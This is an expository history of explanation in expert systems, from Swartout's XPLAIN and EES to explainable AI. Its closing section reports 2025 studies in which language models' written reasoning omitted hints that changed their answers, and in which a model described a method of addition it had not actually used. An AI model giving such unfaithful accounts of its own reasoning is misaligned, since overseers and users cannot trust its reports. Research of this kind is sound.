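toxicity score = 4 × high-specificity signs + 2 × moderate-specificity signs + 1 × low-specificity signs

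Each term is the program's combined assessment of the signs in that class. A given assessment therefore counts four times as much for highly specific signs, such as the tachycardia above, as for signs with many other possible causes.

The change of plan was a useful test of the separation between facts and methods. Swartout only had to add the specificity of each sign to the domain model. Most of the changes were to the domain principles, as one would expect when the medicine is the same but the doctor uses it differently. He did not have to change the Writer's algorithm.

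However, the explanations were less complete. XPLAIN could report that a sign was "highly specific", a class that summarises clinical experience, but could not explain why the sign belonged to it. It also had no recorded reason for the weights of 4, 2 and 1. The causal plan would have given fuller reasons, but not the ones a cardiologist used.

### Was automatic programming necessary?

Swartout had expected automatic programming to be too hard, so he originally planned to write the Advisor himself and build the record of its development by hand. As he worked, he found that a record good enough to support explanations already contained most of what a computer would need to write the program. He suspected this was generally true, because both tasks depend on representing the same knowledge. If so, there was probably no easier way than automatic programming to produce explanations from an understanding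 of the program.

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, called this a conjecture because automatic programming still had difficult problems to solve. XPLAIN avoided several of them. The Writer did not choose between alternative designs or optimize its programs for efficiency. It also could not go back and try another route if it reached a goal for which it had no principle. It never reached such a goal while writing the digitalis program, but it probably would have with a larger program.

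Programmers could write difficult parts by hand instead of using the Writer, and XPLAIN would translate that code into English as the OWL Advisor had done. XPLAIN could describe what those parts did but not justify them.

Another objection is that XPLAIN should have analysed finished code to work out the reasons behind it, instead of writing a program from medical knowledge. Swartout saw the appeal, since such a system might explain any program, even one whose author had never thought about explanation.

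He doubted that it would be easier, for two reasons. First, code contains only a small part of the knowledge that went into it, so the analyser would need a domain model and principles about as large as XPLAIN's. Preparing that knowledge had been the hard part of XPLAIN, and getting the Writer to use it was relatively easy. Second, the analyser would have to guess, because the same code can fit more than one reason. For example, an instruction to give less digitalis to a patient with an underactive thyroid fits both the mistaken explanation and the correct one.

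This is a good argument for writing new programs the way Swartout did. It is less useful to people who want to understand a large program they already depend on, because they would have to reconstruct its medical knowledge and then replace the code.

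## From XPLAIN to explainable AI, 1983 to 2026

XPLAIN had not produced a complete Digitalis Advisor when Swartout published his article on it in 1983. The Writer had rebuilt the parts that anticipate and detect poisoning. Swartout wrote that the new Advisor still needed routines to judge whether the drug was helping, principles for adjusting the dose based on benefit and harm, and the model of how the body excretes digitalis. He expected the remaining work to take a fair amount of programming but present no major conceptual obstacles.

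That forecast was reasonable for the benefit routines, which could follow the pattern of the toxicity routines. It is harder to judge for the dose adjustment, because Silverman's table of nine states includes decisions such as when to abandon the drug, and Swartout had not shown that the Writer could derive these from general principles.

He also hoped that other programs could reuse the work. Most of the principles for anticipating digitalis sensitivity would apply to any drug, so a programmer might build an advisor for another drug mainly by supplying a new domain model.

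### Gaps in the explanations

XPLAIN could not explain its constraints, the conditions that the Writer checked before it used a principle. Swartout had left them out of the explanations because they seemed to concern only the computer, but he admitted that this was not entirely right. Whether two sensitivities add to each other's effect is a medical question, and the MIT group had found the thyroid mistake by asking it. A doctor whose patient had both low potassium and high calcium could not find out from XPLAIN why two dose reductions were safer than one.

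A doctor also could not find out how much a recommendation mattered. Swartout imagined the program recommending, at 11 p.m., no digitalis for three hours and then 0.25 mg. A doctor who followed this exactly would have to wake the patient at 2 a.m. Digitalis stays in the body so long that a few hours make little difference, and most doctors would give the dose earlier. Swartout was reluctant to add rules about sleep, because the program might end up containing more about hospital routine than about digitalis. He thought it would be better to print a note that the timing was flexible.

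Swartout also proposed that XPLAIN tell "white lies" to make its explanations easier to understand. Older versions of the Advisor cut the dose by a fixed fraction when potassium fell below a threshold, while the newest version used a sliding scale. A teacher might describe the threshold first, because it is simpler, and correct it afterwards. Swartout suggested that the Writer keep its old programs and record how they differed from the new ones, so that XPLAIN could do the same. The record would also help a doctor who returned after a long absence and wondered why slightly low potassium now led to such a small dose reduction.

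Swartout found all of these gaps himself. The article reports no test of XPLAIN's explanations on doctors, since the informal trials of 1979 had used the OWL Advisor. He judged the new explanations superior by comparing printed samples. The new samples read much better, but he did not measure whether doctors understood them or made better decisions with them.

### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout moved to the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California (USC) and began a successor project, Explainable Expert Systems (EES). In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore (1985) argued that expert systems were both bad at explaining themselves and hard to maintain because their builders had not recorded the knowledge and reasoning behind the design. According to Swartout, Paris and Moore in *Explanations in knowledge systems*, the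 US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, supported EES under its Strategic Computing Initiative.

The project's main demonstration was the Program Enhancement Advisor, which recommended improvements to programs written in the language Lisp. One recommendation was to replace the instruction `setq` with `setf`. Both store a value, but `setq` can store it only in a simple variable, while `setf` can also store it in other places, such as part of a list. An ordinary expert system would have contained the rule "replace setq with setf" without the reason for it, just as the OWL Advisor had contained a calcium threshold without any information about calcium's effect on the heart.

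EES derived the recommendation from general methods and a store of definitions. XPLAIN's Writer had no way forward when it met a goal for which it had no principle. The new program writer could restate the goal in equivalent terms and search again. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, follows it through the example:

1. The user wants a program that is easier to maintain. A general plan turns this into the goal of applying all the transformations that enhance maintainability, but no plan matches that goal.
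2. The stored facts divide transformations into local ones, which a programmer can spot in a single expression, and distributed ones, which involve several places in the program. The program writer splits the goal in two.
3. No plan matches the local half either. By definition, a transformation enhances maintainability if the new instruction has a more general use than the old one, so the program writer puts this definition into the goal.
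4. It then lists the individual transformations that fit. The change from `setq` to `setf` is one of them, and a plan exists for applying it.

The third step introduces the reason for the advice, and the program writer records it. A programmer who doubts that `setf` is easier to maintain can see the definition behind the claim and disagree with it.

The stored definitions also let users ask what a term meant, which XPLAIN had not allowed. The participant in 1979 who did not know whether abnormal but unchanging kidneys counted as "stable" could have asked for a definition, if a programmer had stored one. EES still depended on the user to notice the confusion, so someone who confidently misread "stable" would have typed the wrong answer.

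Paris argues that the same design makes a program easier to change. In a conventional system one fact may affect many rules, and the maintainer has to find them all. In EES the maintainer edits the definition or the method once, then runs the program writer again. The explanations change too, because they come from the same store. Paris supports this sensible argument by describing the design, and gives no figures on how long changes took. Besides the Lisp advisor, the team built a prototype for diagnosing faults in computer networks and another to assist cardiologists in intensive care. She describes all three as demonstration-size, so they did not test maintenance where it is hardest, in a large system that many people change over several years.

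### Explanation as conversation

XPLAIN recorded which causal links it had described, to avoid repeating them, but not what each sentence was meant to achieve. Moore and Swartout came to regard explanation as a kind of conversation, in which the program had to interpret a follow-up question in light of its earlier answers.

Their system planned each answer from an aim, such as persuading the user to replace `setq`. One way to persuade people is to show that an action serves a goal they already have. The program writer's record supplied six candidate goals, ranging from applying this one transformation to enhancing the program as a whole. The planner chose better maintainability because the user had asked for it, which made it the most specific goal the planner could assume the user shared. It then saved the whole plan, including the purpose of every part of the answer.

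The saved plan was useful when the user typed "why?" a second time, after the program had printed that changing `setq` to `setf` enhances maintainability. MYCIN and XPLAIN would both have treated the second "why?" as a question about the next higher goal. Paris points out that most people would be asking about the statement they had just read. EES interpreted it that way and printed the definition of a maintainability-enhancing transformation.

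In the same session the user asks what a "generalized variable" is, receives a rather dense definition, and types "Huh?" The system uses the saved plan to recognize its last answer as a definition that failed, then switches strategy and gives examples. It cannot identify which part of the definition caused the trouble, but people often try an example in that situation too.

### Do justifications help?

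William Clancey had meanwhile reached a similar conclusion by trying to teach with MYCIN's rules. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, recounts Clancey's example of a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under seven. The rule makes little sense to someone who doesn't know that the drug discolours young children's teeth. Clancey's new program, NEOMYCIN, concentrated on something else the rules left out, the strategy of diagnosis. It stored its tasks and the methods for carrying them out separately from the medical facts. If a user asked why it mattered whether a patient had recently been in hospital, NEOMYCIN could reply that it was filling out the diagnosis by looking into the patient's medical history. Such answers explained why the program was asking a question at that point, rather than giving the medical facts behind an action, as XPLAIN's best answers did.

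By 1991 there were thus three recognised ways to explain an expert system's advice. Southwick illustrates them with a program that blames a dead car engine on a clogged fuel filter:

| Type | Explanation |
|---|---|
| **Trace** | The user reported that the engine spluttered, and a rule links spluttering to the filter |
| **Strategy** | There are three engine subsystems to check, and the symptoms made the fuel system the best place to start |
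| **Justification** | A clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor |

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared trace, strategy and justification explanations in a laboratory. They remarked that, some two decades after MYCIN, there was little empirical evidence that explanations affected users. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system that offered all three types. The explanations made its advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes the most.

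This supports Swartout's belief that professionals want reasons from their own field. But the study had only twenty participants, used a simulated system and dealt with auditing. Ye and Johnson expected the result to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check. Digitalis therapy fits the first two conditions well but the third only partly, because a doctor can monitor the patient's heart.

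A bigger problem is that acceptance is only desirable when the advice is good. A well-worded medical reason for the old thyroid rule might have made a doctor more likely to accept the wrong target dose than a number alone would have. Southwick proposed the stricter standard that an explanation should enable users to refute the advice as well as act on it. To test that, an experimenter would have to include some wrong conclusions and count how many the users caught with and without justifications.

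A dissertation, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, also found that justifications strongly influenced users' opinions. They even improved ratings of features they did not affect, such as ease of use. This suggests caution about opinion measures in general, since a user who likes the justifications may rate everything higher. The study also found that requiring a single keystroke to display an explanation could affect whether people looked at it. XPLAIN's users had to type "why?", so busy doctors might have missed its explanations.

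Evidence about what users gain from explanations remained limited for a long time. Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed the field in *Explanations from intelligent systems* and found that these benefits were still poorly understood.

### A landmark that few people used

Researchers took XPLAIN seriously from the start. Clancey and Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's main developer, reprinted Swartout's 1981 conference paper in a 1984 anthology of medical AI. According to the introductory note, the Digitalis Advisor programs influenced later research on explanation, and their main lesson was that the way Swartout represented knowledge mattered more than better English. Clancey was not a neutral judge, since he had reached much the same conclusion about MYCIN.

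Later writers with less of a stake in XPLAIN also used it as an example. Southwick chose it as the main example of "deep" explanation and called Swartout's approach simple but powerful. Tong's machine translation paper, *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, used it as the standard example of a program that explains its own knowledge base. Within about seven years, XPLAIN had become a reference point outside medicine.

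XPLAIN's influence on particular programs is harder to establish. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe ABEL, an MIT program for disorders of the body's salts and acids, as based on XPLAIN's ideas. According to the note in the 1984 anthology, ABEL's model of the individual patient came partly from the first Digitalis Advisor. These accounts are compatible, because ABEL could have taken its patient model from the Advisor and its explanations from XPLAIN. But ABEL's author, Ramesh Patil, belonged to the same MIT group as Swartout and published in the same year, so the two may have influenced each other.

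The case against calling XPLAIN a landmark is that hardly anyone built working systems this way. Commercial expert system packages kept using rule traces and stored text because, Southwick explains, their makers had not designed them to capture the extra knowledge that better explanations require. Thirteen years later, Lacave and Diez found that research on explanation consisted of isolated efforts seldom used in practice, and that most expert systems gave even worse explanations than MYCIN had.

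Medical expert systems in general were also struggling. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, reported that few programs, if any, were actively advising physicians. They cited XPLAIN, which came from a thesis Szolovits had supervised, and Clancey's work as evidence that programs based on causes can leave a trail of reasoning that a computer can turn into English. They thought it unreasonable for doctors to rely on a program without such explanations, but warned that detailed causal reasoning could make diagnosis impractically slow, even on fast computers. XPLAIN had avoided this delay by doing its causal reasoning before the doctor used the program, which suited a stable set of dosing rules better than the open-ended diagnosis of a new patient.

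Someone also had to write down the knowledge XPLAIN used. XPLAIN found three sensitivities using its principle for anticipating toxicity, and even this small area required careful work to establish the causes. Internal medicine as a whole has far more causes and exceptions. It seems fair to call XPLAIN a landmark in the theory of explanation, because it identified what was missing from earlier explanations and showed one way to supply it, but it remained a demonstration as a method for building software.

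### The name "explainable AI"

Later writers often credit the term "explainable AI" to Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso, who used it in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004). Their system was part of Full Spectrum Command, a training game for the US Army that Quicksilver Software, Fisher's employer, developed with USC's Institute for Creative Technologies. After an exercise, students could question the simulated soldiers about what they had done. Van Lent and his colleagues cited explanation in medical expert systems as a precedent.

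Van Lent worked at the Institute for Creative Technologies, where Swartout, who had developed EES at a different institute, was director of technology. Van Lent therefore probably knew Swartout's work, but this does not show that Swartout suggested the name.

### When nobody wrote the reasons

By the time the term "explainable AI" became common, the systems that most needed explaining were learned models, whose rules are not written by a programmer. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit its examples or earn a high score, and no step requires anyone to record a reason.

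Swartout observed that a program can work without containing the knowledge that justifies it, and this is also true of neural networks. He advised against working backwards from a finished program to its reasons, but with neural networks that is now often the only option. He also warned that the same code can fit several reasons, a problem that is worse in a neural network because its parts have no names.

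Language models can write out their reasoning in fluent English before they answer, but that text can leave out things that influenced the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

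The experiment tests an artificial kind of influence, and a low score does not make the rest of the reasoning irrelevant. A model may need its written steps to solve a long problem. But the finding shows that those steps can't be treated as a full record of the model's reasoning.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared a model's explanation of its answer with its internal workings. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. They then asked the model how it had got the answer, and its reply described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The reply was a good justification of the answer, because the school method does give 95, but a poor description of how the model had reached it.

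XPLAIN's Writer derived both the instruction to reduce the dose and the explanation about potassium from the same fact in the domain model, that low potassium increases automaticity. If a programmer had deleted that fact and run the Writer again, both would have disappeared. A language model's printed reason has no such guaranteed connection to its answer. Someone can delete or rewrite the reason and may still get the same answer.

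The guarantee, however, did not cover the correctness of the stored facts or of the numbers that people typed in. A learned model consists almost entirely of numbers that no person chose, and such a guarantee would not cover them either.
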